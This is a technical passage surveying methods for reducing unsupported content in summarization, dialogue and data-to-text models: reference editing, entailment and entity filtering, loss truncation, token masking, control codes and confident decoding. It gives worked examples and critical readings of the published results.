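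The experiment is strong evidence that the references matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unsupported content, because the editors also gave the wizard a new persona, taught it to admit ignorance, and discouraged copying and generic replies. In a separate test with 200 questions that the snippet couldn't answer, raters judged 83.2% of replies appropriate for the model trained with the contrastive loss and edited data, compared with 33.3% for the model trained with loss truncation and the original data. Much of that improvement probably comes from examples of how to admit ignorance, which the dataset would lack if the editors had only deleted unsupported sentences.

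The test messages also came from edited conversations, which might favour the models trained on such conversations. Dziri and colleagues therefore tested T5 on the unedited test sets of all three datasets. In each cell of the next table, the first figure is for T5 trained on that dataset's original replies, and the second is for T5 trained on the edited Wizard data.

| Test set | Unsupported replies | Cooperative | Engaging |
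|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% → 24.2% | 2.96 → 3.54 | 1.39 → 2.78 |
| CMU-DoG | 68.4% → 48.4% | 3.43 → 3.29 | 1.57 → 2.14 |
| Topical-Chat | 71.4% → 41.0% | 3.53 → 3.07 | 2.56 → 2.20 |

Unsupported replies became less common on every dataset, including those not used in training. Reply quality improved on Wizard but not consistently on the other datasets. On Topical-Chat, replies became less cooperative and less engaging. The researchers report both declines on CMU-DoG too, but their figures show that engagingness rose there.

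These ratings show no amplification as large as GPT-2's on Wizard. After training on the original Wizard replies, T5 gave unsupported replies 48.0% or 55.8% of the time, depending on the test set, less often than the human wizards by any of the three counts. On CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, its rate was slightly above the rates that experts found in the references. The procedures differed, however, because raters here first set aside replies that they couldn't understand without the snippet.

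Once the references were cleaned, T5's replies contained unsupported content about four times as often as the references did. After training on the edited replies, T5 added unsupported content in 23.2% of its own, compared with 5.6% of the edited replies that the workers checked. The ratio between the models and the annotators' sentences on ToTTo was roughly the same. Pretraining is one likely contributor, since it exposed T5 to a great deal of text before it saw any edited reply.

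## Removing training pairs with unsupported content

FaithDial's crowd workers rewrote replies one at a time, whereas a program that deletes references with unsupported content needs no new writing and can process millions of pairs. Deletion should be enough if the loss argument is right, but in practice a filter misses some unsupported content and removes some faithful references. It also leaves the model fewer examples from which to learn everything else.

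### Dropping headlines that do not follow from the article

Gigaword pairs each headline with only the first sentence of its article. *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki, 2020) had three people judge whether that sentence supported the headline, and it did in 70.3% of 1,000 test pairs. When the whole article was the source, 92.8% of headlines were supported. In a Japanese collection that uses the first three sentences of newspaper articles as sources, switching to the full articles raised support from 61.4% to 94.2%. Most of the divergence therefore comes from cutting the articles short. Restoring the full text would have fixed much of it, but training on longer sources takes more compute, and the Japanese training data doesn't include the full articles.

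The researchers fine-tuned an entailment model on the human judgements and removed every training pair it rejected. The model correctly classified 91.7% of the held-out English pairs and 83.9% of the held-out Japanese ones. Filtering left 71% of the English training pairs, close to the share that people had accepted, but only 49% of the Japanese ones, so the Japanese filter probably discarded many faithful headlines.

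They also made a third training set for each language, using a model to write new headlines for the articles whose original headlines they had removed. The table shows how the same type of model performed after training on each set.

| Test data | Training data | Entailed, by the classifier | Truthful, by one judge | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | All pairs (3.8 million) | 85.8% | 77.1% | 35.8 |
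| English | Filtered (2.7 million) | 91.5% | not judged | 35.2 |
| English | Filtered, plus model-written headlines (3.8 million) | 93.6% | 85.3% | 35.9 |
| Japanese | All pairs (1.7 million) | 90.3% | 89.9% | 48.1 |
| Japanese | Filtered (0.8 million) | 95.7% | not judged | 46.1 |
| Japanese | Filtered, plus model-written headlines (1.7 million) | 96.3% | 92.7% | 45.6 |

With filtering alone, the classifier rejected about 40% fewer English headlines, and ROUGE dropped only slightly. But the same classifier chose the training data and scored the outputs, so the human judgements matter more, and they are limited. One person judged 109 headlines per model and language. The number judged truthful rose from 84 to 93 in English and from 98 to 101 in Japanese. These differences could be due to chance, and they reflect the combined effect of the filter and the model-written headlines.

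In one example, the source reports that suspected Muslim militants killed five men in a village but doesn't name the country. The model trained on all pairs placed the killings in Kashmir, but they happened in southern Egypt. The model trained on the third set wrote only "Suspected Muslim Militants Kill Five".

A filter of this kind can remove most of a dataset. *mFACE* (2022) describes an entailment filter for news summaries in 45 languages. The classifier accepted between 28% (Punjabi) and 69% (Japanese) of the references, and fewer than half in all but three languages. Scottish Gaelic went from 1,313 training pairs to 557, and the researchers warn that summaries may get worse with so few examples. Katja Filippova filtered more heavily in her experiment with control codes, training one model on only the cleanest fifth of the WikiBio pairs.

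### Dropping references with names that the source lacks

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) used a simpler test in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. A standard tool finds the names of people, places, organisations and events in each reference, and a program looks for them in the article. If a name is missing, the program deletes the reference sentence containing it, or the whole pair if the reference has only one sentence. Part of a name is enough for a match, so "Obama" in the article supports "Barack Obama" in the reference. The program ignores dates and numbers because writers express them in too many ways for matching to be reliable.

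To measure the result, the researchers used the share of names in a summary that also occur in the source:

$$\text{prec}_s = \frac{N(h \cap s)}{N(h)},$$

where $N(h)$ is the number of names in the summary and $N(h \cap s)$ is the number of those with a match in the source. They fine-tuned BART on each dataset before and after filtering.

| Dataset | Names in references that the source contains | Training pairs removed | Names in BART's outputs that the source contains |
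|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 96.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% → 99.9% |
| Newsroom | 90.6% | 7.2% | 97.0% → 98.0% |
| XSum | 79.0% | 33.6% | 93.6% → 98.2% |

On datasets whose references contained more unsupported names, BART added more of them and filtering helped more. On XSum, filtering reduced the share of unsupported names from 6.4% to 1.8%, while ROUGE-1 hardly changed (45.6 to 45.4) even though a third of the pairs were removed. BART's summaries still contained 79.6% of the names in the references, compared with 80.3% before filtering, so the model had not simply stopped using names.

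However, the test set makes the problem look smaller than it is. Nan and colleagues also removed test articles whose references contain names missing from the article, which was about a third of the XSum test set. Models are probably most likely to add names when summarizing those articles. The measure also doesn't detect invented events or real names in the wrong roles.

Filtering seems to make other remedies more effective. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) tested a mechanism that encourages a model to copy names from the source. The mechanism gained 0.66 points over PEGASUS on the original XSum pairs and 7.98 on filtered pairs. A model can hardly learn to copy names from the source when its references often contain names that the source doesn't.

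### Ignoring only the unsupported words

Deleting a pair because of one unsupported word wastes the rest of the reference. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, kept every XSum pair and left the unsupported words out of the loss. If $m_t$ is 0 for a word that a detector marks as unsupported and 1 for every other word, the loss is

$$-\sum_t m_t \log \hat p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

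For the made-up example reference "Marlow Bay is to close its 1930s swimming pool", the loss would not penalize the model for giving "1930s" a low probability, but the model would still learn from the rest of the sentence.

The method depends on marking the right words. Suppose a detector marks both "in" and "2014" in the missing-year example. Only the 40 references that stop without a year still affect the model's choice at that point, so the loss is lowest for a model that always stops. If the detector marks only "2014", the model still learns to write "in" 60% of the time, and it may then pick a year using only what it learned in pretraining.

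Goyal and Durrett's detector judges each grammatical link between two words separately. For a summary in which police arrest people over seven illegal games, it might accept the link between "seven" and "games" but reject one that makes the games the thing arrested. They found that training it required people to mark errors word by word in XSum summaries. Earlier detectors, trained on artificial mistakes such as replacing "Norfolk" with "Ohio", did badly on the errors that summarizers make.

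Goyal and Durrett report that excluding the unsupported words from the loss made summarizers more factual than ordinary training did. However, this doesn't directly address errors that misrepresent the article, which made up 40% of the errors in 100 BART summaries on XSum. The other 60% added information. On CNN/DM, only 14% of the model summaries Goyal and Durrett examined contained errors, and most of those were misrepresentations.

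### Skipping the examples with the highest loss

These filters all need a second program to judge the references. Kang and Hashimoto used the summarizer's own loss instead. Among their hand-checked Gigaword headlines, more than 80% of those with a loss above 40 required facts that the source lacked. Their method, loss truncation, therefore skips the examples with the highest loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LT}(x, y) = \begin{cases} -\log \hat p(y \mid x) & \text{if } -\log \hat p(y \mid x) < q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

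The developer chooses the fraction $c$ of examples to skip, and the cutoff $q$ is the loss that a fraction $c$ of examples exceed. Training starts with the ordinary loss on all the data, because early losses are high for every reference and don't separate good references from bad ones. At this stage, even a headline with an invented day can help the model learn fluent wording. Afterward, a program updates $q$ from the last 10,000 losses, and examples with losses above $q$ no longer change the model.

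The following five headlines and their losses are hypothetical.

| Headline | Loss | Skipped if c = 0.2 | Skipped if c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the source in common words | 14 | no | no |
| Adds a weekday that the source lacks | 19 | no | no |
| Restates the source at greater length | 22 | no | no |
| Restates the source in unusual words | 31 | no | yes |
| Adds an unexpected name | 45 | yes | yes |

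With $c = 0.2$, the cutoff lies between 31 and 45, and the model learns from the first four headlines. Their average loss is 21.5, compared with 26.2 for all five. With $c = 0.4$, the cutoff lies between 22 and 31, so training also skips a faithful headline, and the average falls to 18.3. The added weekday stays in both cases because weekdays are easy to guess and add little to the loss. Truncation removes whatever is hard to predict, so it helps only if unsupported content is harder to predict than faithful content.

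Kang and Hashimoto also give a theoretical reason for the method. They want a model whose texts a perfect classifier could not tell from human ones. Total variation, a distance between 0 and 1, measures how far a model is from that goal. The ordinary loss controls this distance only indirectly, through the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to even one reference. If $p_t$ is the distribution of references that remain after a fraction $c$ is removed, then

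$$|\hat p - p_{\text{ref}}|_{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat p) + 2c + c^2.$$

A model that matches 80% of the references perfectly and never produces the other 20% has a total variation distance of 0.2. The ordinary bound on this distance is infinite, but with $c = 0.2$ the divergence term is zero and the new bound is $\sqrt{0.44}$, or about 0.66. The new bound holds whichever 20% the model fails to produce, though, so it isn't evidence that the high-loss references are the unsupported ones.

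In their main experiment on Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto set $c$ to 0.6. Only about 35% of the headlines included facts missing from the article, so at least a quarter of all headlines were faithful but skipped in training. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The average rating was 3.79 for the truncated model, 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines.

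But the truncated model had an extra selection step. The researchers sampled many headlines from it and picked one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from truncation and how much from this selection. In the FaithDial experiment, which had no such step, truncation reduced T5's unsupported replies far less than editing the references did.

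### Truncation and filtering on five datasets

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, compared these approaches on five datasets. Besides XSum and CNN/DM, they used Cochrane, which pairs the abstracts of medical reviews with plain-language versions, and two collections of simplified sentences, MedEasi (medical) and ASSET (general). For each dataset, they fine-tuned a version of BART for one pass through the data in five ways:

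- with the ordinary loss;
- with loss truncation;
- with a variant that decides which examples to skip from the loss on names, dates and numbers alone (and medical terms in the medical datasets);
- after deleting every reference sentence that contains a name, date or number absent from the source;
- after deleting every pair with such a reference.

The table shows the percentage of outputs that contain at least one of these items when the source doesn't. The first column of figures shows the same percentage for 100 references from each test set.

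| Dataset | References | Ordinary loss | Loss truncation | Truncation by names | Sentences deleted | Pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 68 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| MedEasi | 80 | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| ASSET | 14 | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| CNN/DM | 74 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| XSum | 83 | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

With the ordinary loss, the models' rates of unsupported content were within about seven points of their references' rates on every dataset except MedEasi. The loss argument predicts this closeness, and all five datasets were tested with the same base model and measure. The paper's headline reductions of 26.8 points on CNN/DM and 3.3 on XSum are relative to loss truncation. Relative to the ordinary loss, the reductions are 36.1 and 7.6 points.

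The XSum result is the most discouraging. Deleting pairs with unsupported content cut the training set from 204,045 to 110,745, but the share of outputs with an unsupported item fell only from 76.9% to 69.3%. Deleting sentences instead is effectively the same on XSum, because each reference is one sentence. It left 110,754 pairs and a rate of 70.0%.

The filter may have been less strict than the measure. If 83% of XSum's references contain an unsupported item, a filter using the same rule should have removed about 83% of the pairs, but this one removed 46%. Many of the remaining references probably still contained items that would count as unsupported in an output.

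On CNN/DM, deleting sentences cut the rate of unsupported content from 68.1% to 32.0% and kept over 99% of the pairs. Deleting whole pairs removed 35% of them and lowered the rate only to 66.7%. Both training sets had passed the same filter, so leftover unsupported content probably doesn't explain the gap. Length is a more likely explanation, because deleting sentences shortens the references and the model may learn to write less. ROUGE rose from 29.9 to 34.5, so the outputs matched the references more closely.

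The high CNN/DM rates are also doubtful. Nan and colleagues found an average of 0.15 names per CNN/DM reference that were missing from the article, so at most 15% of references can contain such a name. Flores and Cohan found an unsupported item in 74% of references. Their count included dates and numbers, which Nan and colleagues had left out because articles and summaries write them differently, so some of the items they counted may have been in the article in another form.

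Many Cochrane plain-language summaries say how recent the evidence is, giving a date that isn't in the abstract. After ordinary fine-tuning, BART wrote that the evidence for one review was up to date as of February 2019. An earlier system gave two dates, March and May 2017, in one summary. The model trained after sentence deletion still produced dates for that review, but the one trained after pair deletion did not, although it had learned from only 245 of the original 3,568 pairs.

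Truncation by names made the largest cut on Cochrane, from 69.3% to 20.6%. But ROUGE halved, from 44.7 to 21.8, and the sample output contains garbled phrases such as "transabdominal amniotics". The method adds up the loss on all the names, dates and numbers in a reference, so a reference with many of them is likely to be skipped even if the source supports each one. A model that rarely sees such references may learn to leave out specific facts, and its rate of unsupported ones would then fall because it states fewer of them. The cut on ASSET was also large, but the ROUGE score listed for it, 45.1, is identical to MedEasi's and may be a copying error.

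### Why truncation does little on XSum

Loss truncation works only if unsupported references have a higher loss than faithful ones. Flores and Cohan found only a small difference after one pass through the data, and the two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them. Most words in a reference are ordinary, and their losses hide the difference in the few words that matter. The difference was clearer when Flores and Cohan looked only at the names, dates and numbers in references with unsupported content, except on XSum.

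| Dataset | Average loss, unsupported items | Average loss, supported items |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 1.59 | 0.33 |
| MedEasi | 2.07 | 0.44 |
| ASSET | 3.39 | 0.30 |
| CNN/DM | 1.84 | 1.45 |
| XSum | 0.95 | 1.35 |

On Cochrane, these averages correspond to probabilities of about 20% for an unsupported item and 72% for a supported one. On XSum, the probabilities are about 39% and 26%, so the unsupported items were easier for the model to predict. A rule that skips examples with surprising names would therefore tend to remove supported names on XSum and keep unsupported ones.

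The base model may be responsible for this. Flores and Cohan started from a version of BART that other researchers had already fine-tuned on XSum, including its unsupported references. One more pass through a cleaner version of the same data may not have been enough to undo the effect of that training. The XSum results are therefore weak evidence of what filtering would do for a model that had never been trained on the unfiltered pairs. Nan and colleagues started from a general version of BART, which may be part of the reason they saw a larger effect.

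Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) provide a contrast in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*. They also started from general versions of BART and PEGASUS, and saved copies of each model during fine-tuning. One XSum article describes a suspect package at an MP's office, and its reference adds the word "Party", which the article doesn't support. BART learned to predict "package" early and with high confidence, but learned "Party" later and with less confidence. The researchers saw the same pattern, which truncation depends on, in unsupported words generally.

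They also found that, after only a tenth of its training, BART copied as few phrases as the XSum references did, while its rate of factual errors kept rising gradually. This weakens the objection that XSum models make errors only because the task demands new wording, since the amount of new wording had stopped changing.

Goyal and colleagues then applied truncation to single words instead of whole summaries. After some ordinary training, they ignored the words with the highest loss in each reference. This was similar to Goyal and Durrett's method but did not use a detector to choose the words. They report a substantial gain in factuality on XSum with no return to copying. They measured factuality with a detector that Goyal and Durrett had built.

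A second problem, which affects all five datasets, is how Flores and Cohan count unsupported content. Matching names, dates and numbers misses invented events, wrong occupations and supported names in false relationships, and it can flag correct items that the source words differently. A filter that uses the same kind of matching will leave the additions it misses in the training data. Flores and Cohan acknowledge that they did not study contradictions or omissions.

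### Cleaning chart summaries

Outside news, Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) went further in *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, where the task is to describe the data in a chart. They tested the mechanism both by adding unsupported sentences to clean references and by deleting them from divergent ones. In one example, 53% of US drivers in a survey had been the target of a rude gesture. An existing system wrote 4%, and added that the survey took place online and that all the participants had a valid driving licence, neither of which the chart shows.

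Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suspected that the wrong percentage and the added details had different causes. Earlier systems had received the chart's numbers and labels in separate lists, so the model had to work out which number belonged to which label. The researchers put each label next to its number and included the chart's title and axis labels. They then fine-tuned T5 and checked 50 outputs. None misrepresented the chart, but 18 still contained outside information, as did 20 of the 50 references they read from the dataset.

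To test whether such references were the cause, they used Autochart, a dataset whose summaries were constructed to match the charts. They had GPT-2 continue a random sentence from each summary and inserted the result elsewhere in the summary. T5 trained on the original summaries produced no hallucinations in 50 outputs, while T5 trained on the altered summaries added outside information in 27 of 50. This is the cleanest evidence in this section that unsupported references cause unsupported outputs, because the charts and the model were the same in both conditions. But the inserted sentences were cruder than what a human writer would add, and they evidently damaged the model in other ways, since 43 of the 50 outputs from the model trained on them were also repetitive.

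For the divergent dataset, the researchers split each reference into sentences, used an entailment model to score each sentence against the chart's data, and deleted those that scored 0.3 or less. Only 69 of 100 references were filtered correctly, partly because the entailment model was trained on ordinary prose, not lists of numbers. Even so, training on the filtered references reduced the number of outputs with hallucinations from 18 to 4 out of 50.

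Five crowd workers rated each summary, and the researchers took no part in the scoring. The workers found outside information in 17% of cases, down from 38%, and correct values in 76%, up from 56%. Ratings of how informative the summaries were fell from 3.8 to 3.6 out of 5, which could be chance. The summaries also became shorter, and 28% were now a single sentence. As with the trimmed basketball reports, some of the improvement may come from the model writing less.

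### Using unsupported content as a counterexample

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended filtering to individual claims and to text that models write. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares ways to remove incorrect claims from training documents before merging the rest. These filters test whether a claim is true, not whether a source supports it. The researchers conclude that models' internal beliefs about what is true can help.

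Other recent methods keep unsupported content and train the model to avoid it. In preference training, a model sees a preferred and a rejected answer to the same input and learns to favour the first. *TrueBrief* (2026) describes a program that creates rejected summaries by adding unsupported details to good ones, altering anywhere from one sentence to all of them. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) combines preference training with a detector that guides revisions to hospital summaries, after ordinary fine-tuning had increased the number of unsupported medical conditions and procedures.

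## Control codes that tell the model how well supported a reference is

Developers can keep a divergent reference instead of deleting it, and add a control code to its source. The code is a label that indicates how much of the reference the source supports. After training, they always set the code to the best-supported value. Earlier systems used control codes for properties that are easy to measure, such as the length or tense of a sentence.

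With a code $c$, the loss becomes $-\log \hat p(y \mid x, c)$, so the model learns a separate output distribution for each label. In the missing-year example, 60 of 100 references add a year. Suppose a program labels those 60 as unsupported and the other 40 as supported. The loss is then lowest for a model that always adds a year under "unsupported" and never adds one under "supported".

Suppose the program mislabels 6 of the 60 references that add a year as supported, and 4 of the 40 that don't as unsupported. The "supported" group then has 42 references, 6 of which add a year, so a model that samples will add a year to about 14% of its summaries instead of 60%. A filter that used the same program would keep the same 42 references and lead to the same 14%. But with codes, the model can also learn how to write a summary from the other 58 references.

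### Two ways to score a biography

Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, tried control codes on WikiBio, where crowd workers had found extra information in 62% of the references. She compared two ways of scoring a reference from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more unsupported content.

The overlap score is the share of the reference's words that are missing from the table. If $W_y$ is the set of words in the reference and $W_x$ the set in the table, then

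$$\text{hal}_{WO}(x, y) = 1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|}.$$

The language-model score compares two models with the same design. One is an ordinary language model that learns only from the references and never sees a table. The other is a conditional model, which sees the table as well. Both predict each word of the reference from the words before it. If the table lists a birth month, the conditional model should put most of its probability on that month, while the language model has to spread its probability over all twelve. If the table doesn't support the next word, the conditional model will tend to expect something from the table instead, and the language model may do better. The score is the share of words that the conditional model guesses wrongly and the language model finds more likely:

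$$\text{hal}_{LM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathbb{1}\left[\tilde w_t \neq w_t \ \text{and}\ p_{LM}(w_t) > p_{LM_x}(w_t)\right].$$

Here $w_t$ is the actual word at position $t$, $\tilde w_t$ is the conditional model's prediction, and $p_{LM}$ and $p_{LM_x}$ are the probabilities from the language model and the conditional model.

This example reuses the shortened box for Michael Dahlquist, which contains his name, "Seattle" and "drummer", with the reference "Dahlquist was a drummer in Silkworm". The probabilities below are invented.

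| Word | Conditional model's guess | Probability, language model | Probability, conditional model | Counts in overlap score | Counts in language-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlquist | Dahlquist | 0.0001 | 0.90 | no | no |
| was | was | 0.40 | 0.60 | yes | no |
| a | a | 0.50 | 0.70 | yes | no |
| drummer | drummer | 0.002 | 0.80 | no | no |
| in | from | 0.20 | 0.10 | yes | yes |
| Silkworm | Seattle | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | yes | yes |

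The overlap score is 4/6, or 0.67, and the language-model score is 2/6, or 0.33. The overlap score counts "was" and "a" as unsupported, although almost any sentence about Dahlquist needs them. It would also count "percussionist" as unsupported if the reference used it instead of "drummer". The language-model score probably wouldn't, because a model given the table, which contains "drummer", should assign "percussionist" a higher probability than a model without the table, even if it predicts a different word.

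Filippova gives a real example, a reference that calls Ozren Nedoklan a Yugoslav footballer and manager. His table has no occupation field, so the overlap score is high. The language-model score is zero, which she explains by saying that a reader can infer both jobs from the names of his clubs and the dates of his career as a manager. But the table doesn't mention "Yugoslav" either, and the language-model score misses that. The conditional model is the default model trained on the same divergent pairs, so it may have learned to expect some common additions. Loss truncation also misses unsupported words that are easy to guess.

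### What the five labels changed

Filippova ranked the training pairs by score, divided them into five equal groups, and gave each group its own label. She then trained a recurrent network on all the pairs, without pretraining. For new tables, she always used the label of the cleanest group.

Raters judged sentences for 200 test tables, and each sentence received three ratings. They labeled each sentence faithful, mostly faithful or not faithful, often choosing "mostly faithful" for reasonable inferences, such as that a person born in Paris is French. They also counted how many table cells each sentence expressed. The results table includes a model trained only on the cleanest fifth of the pairs by overlap score, and the confident decoding system described in the next part.

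| Model | Faithful | Faithful or mostly | Cells expressed | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 51% | 67% | 4.5 | 41.0 | 75.9 | 42.0 |
| Codes from overlap score | 76% | 82% | 4.3 | 36.5 | 79.5 | 40.9 |
| Codes from language-model score | 66% | 80% | 4.5 | 36.1 | 78.5 | 40.3 |
| Cleanest fifth only | not judged | not judged | not judged | 31.9 | 76.3 | 37.7 |
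| Confident decoding | 68% | 92% | 4.1 | 38.1 | 79.5 | 40.6 |

Both kinds of code made the sentences considerably more faithful. The language-model codes did this without reducing the number of table cells expressed, which Filippova considers her main result. The overlap codes produced more faithful sentences, but these covered slightly less of the table. Raters found 96% and 93% of the two controlled models' sentences fluent, compared with 90% for the default.

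BLEU fell by about five points. Part of that drop is expected, because matching the references' unsupported words also raises BLEU. An earlier system had the highest BLEU in her comparison, 45.4, but raters judged only 41% of its sentences faithful.

Training on only the cleanest fifth of the pairs did much worse than using the codes. PARENT precision was only 0.4 points above the default model's, while recall and BLEU fell sharply. Because the gap was so large, Filippova didn't ask people to rate this model. The result supports keeping all the pairs, at least for a model that has to learn to write from them.

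Short references have less room for additions, so the cleanest label may partly reflect length as well as support. Filippova suspects this of the overlap codes, whose cleanest group may be the shortest fifth of the data. The generated sentences averaged 18.7 word pieces with the language-model codes, 17.8 with the overlap codes and 17.2 with confident decoding. The number of cells they expressed followed the same order. She does not give the default model's length, so some of the gain over it could come from shorter sentences. Length is unlikely to explain the whole gain for the language-model codes, though, because those sentences expressed as many cells as the default model's.

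### Confident decoding

In *Sticking to the Facts*, Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) changed the model itself instead of labelling its input. They suspected that a model adds unsupported content when it does not attend to the source while writing a word that carries information. For example, Frank Lino's infobox mentions the FBI in a photo caption but gives no occupation, and an ordinary pointer-generator called him a criminal defense attorney. He was actually a member of a New York crime family who became an informant.

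They gave each word $y_t$ a confidence score:

$$C_t(y_t) = A_t + (1 - A_t)\, P_B(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

$A_t$ measures how much the model drew on the source for this word, on a scale from 0 to 1. $P_B$ is the probability that a separate language model gives the word. That model learns typical wording, such as "was born in", but gets little information about the particular person. For a name copied from the box, $A_t$ might be 0.9 and $P_B$ close to zero, so the confidence is about 0.9. A common word such as "is" might have an $A_t$ of only 0.3 but a $P_B$ of 0.8, giving 0.86. If the model makes up "attorney", both may be low, say 0.3 and 0.01, giving about 0.31.

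In training, the program randomly keeps or skips each word of the reference and trains the model on the words it keeps. The probability of keeping a word is

$$Q_t(\text{keep}) = \frac{C_t(y_t)^\rho}{C_t(y_t)^\rho + \gamma},$$

where $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are learned. At the start $\rho$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is 1, so every word has an even chance. On WikiBio, $\rho$ rose to about 3.4. At that value, the odds of keeping a word with a confidence of 0.9 are about 42 times the odds for one with 0.3. No outside program labels the references, so the method has to discover the unsupported words as it trains. When the model writes, it also favours confident words, and in some versions drops words below a threshold.

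Tian and colleagues had annotators judge 500 sentences per model, without telling them which model wrote each sentence. The table shows two base models with and without the method. The last two rows use the same threshold for dropping words, but the last row also encourages longer sentences.

| Model | Faithful | Cells covered | Average words | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 79.6% | 39.4% | 19.1 | 93.6% |
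| With confident decoding | 86.8% | 37.8% | 17.0 | 94.6% |
| BERT-to-LSTM | 75.6% | 38.4% | 20.1 | 95.2% |
| With confident decoding | 84.8% | 38.7% | 18.7 | 89.6% |
| With confident decoding, longer sentences | 80.8% | 40.2% | 21.4 | 85.4% |

The pointer-generator became more faithful but also wrote about two fewer words per sentence. For Frank Lino, it now gave his birth details and ended with "is an American". In the last row, faithfulness improved by about five points even though sentences got longer, which is better evidence that the method does more than shorten them. However, fluency fell by almost ten points.

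The pointer-generator with confident decoding seems to be the system that Filippova's raters judged, since its automatic scores are identical. Those raters found 68% of its sentences faithful, compared with 86.8% in Tian and colleagues' evaluation. Tian and colleagues counted a sentence as faithful if either the table or the reference supported it, so they did not penalize additions that were missing from the table but matched the reference. Percentages from different evaluations of WikiBio are therefore not comparable.

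### Three codes for dialogue

Rashkin and colleagues used three codes together for Wizard of Wikipedia. They labelled each of the 73,571 training replies by whether it contained a first-person pronoun, whether an entailment model classified it as supported by the snippet, and how many of its words occurred in the snippet (low, medium or high, with a third of the replies in each group). On average, only 43% of a reply's words occurred in the snippet. To generate new replies, they set the codes to no first person, entailment and high overlap.

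They tested each code separately on T5. The table shows the percentage of replies without a first-person pronoun, the average percentage of a reply's words that appear in the snippet, and the percentage of replies that the entailment model accepted.

| Codes | No first person | Words in snippet | Entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 63.9 | 44.4 |
| First person only | 99.4 | 70.7 | 65.1 |
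| Word overlap only | 63.3 | 76.1 | 60.7 |
| Entailment only | 80.3 | 77.7 | 80.0 |
| All three | 99.9 | 84.2 | 89.4 |

Each code improved all three measures. Even the code based on a simple search for words like "I" and "my" raised the share of entailed replies by more than 20 points, presumably because personal remarks make up much of the unsupported content in this dataset.

The researchers used the same measures to set the codes and to score these results, so they relied more on human ratings. Three people rated 100 replies per system on a scale from 1 to 5. The table also includes resampling, in which the model writes replies until one meets all three criteria, up to a maximum of ten.

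| T5 version | Relevant | Faithful | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.84 | 3.66 | 2.82 |
| Codes | 4.66 | 4.64 | 4.53 |
| Resampling | 4.77 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Codes and resampling | 4.82 | 4.42 | 4.30 |

The codes made replies much more faithful and slightly less relevant. Adding resampling raised the share of test-set replies that the entailment model classified as supported from 89.0% to 94.0%, but people rated those replies less faithful than replies produced with codes alone. The entailment model's classifications evidently don't always match people's judgments of support. In FaithDial's later ratings, codes reduced T5's unsupported replies far less than rewriting the references did.

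A model can satisfy all three codes by copying the snippet. Asked when a chemist made the perfume Chanel No. 5, ordinary T5 answered the 1920s, while T5 with codes repeated the snippet's whole sentence about flappers and the spirit of the decade. The 42% of uncooperative replies from CTRL in the dialogue audit also came from copying. Overlap with the snippet doesn't guarantee truth either. Asked whether George Foreman invented the grill named after him, GPT-2 with codes answered yes and then credited Michael Boehm, the inventor named in the snippet.

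Rashkin and colleagues also trained T5 without codes on only the replies that met all three criteria, about 12,000 or 16% of the total. The entailment model accepted 91.9% of this model's replies on topics from the training data, compared with 89.0% for T5 with codes. BLEU and word overlap were slightly higher too. Filippova found the opposite with the cleanest fifth of WikiBio, and pretraining probably explains the difference. T5 could already write fluent English, so it needed few examples, whereas her network had to learn from the pairs alone. No one rated the filtered model's replies, but the result suggests that codes have less of an advantage over filtering when the model is pretrained. Codes still let one model switch between factual and chatty styles.

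### Labels for single words

A single code for a whole reference can't show which words are supported. Rebuffel and colleagues (2021) note that the reference for the cyclist Kian Emadi might receive a hallucination score of 80%, although part of it is correct. A model would then learn to associate the correct words with a bad label too. The researchers therefore labelled each word to train their three decoding networks.

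Their program scored how well a word $y$ matches a table entry $x$ by how often the two occur together in the dataset:

$$\text{align}(y, x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ occurs in } x \\ \left(\dfrac{co - m}{M - m}\right)^2 & \text{if } m \le co \le M \\ 0 & \text{if } co < m. \end{cases}$$

Here $co$ is the number of times they occur together, $M$ is the highest such count for any word with that entry, and $m$ is a minimum count of 5. If $M$ is 105, a word that occurs 55 times with the entry scores $(50/100)^2$, or 0.25. The program takes each word's best score over the table. It then averages the scores of the nouns, adjectives and numbers in each phrase, and labels the whole phrase unsupported if the average is 0.4 or less.

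On 300 sentences, the program's labels matched human labels for 87.5% of words. People had also marked about 81% of the words it marked as unsupported, but it missed many other words that people had marked.

The researchers could then set the weight of each network during generation. With the unsupported-word network's weight at 0.1, PARENT precision was 79.0. Raising the weight to 0.3 lowered precision to 53.9 and also reduced recall. Setting it to zero raised precision to 80.4 but lowered recall by about one and a half points, so they chose 0.1.

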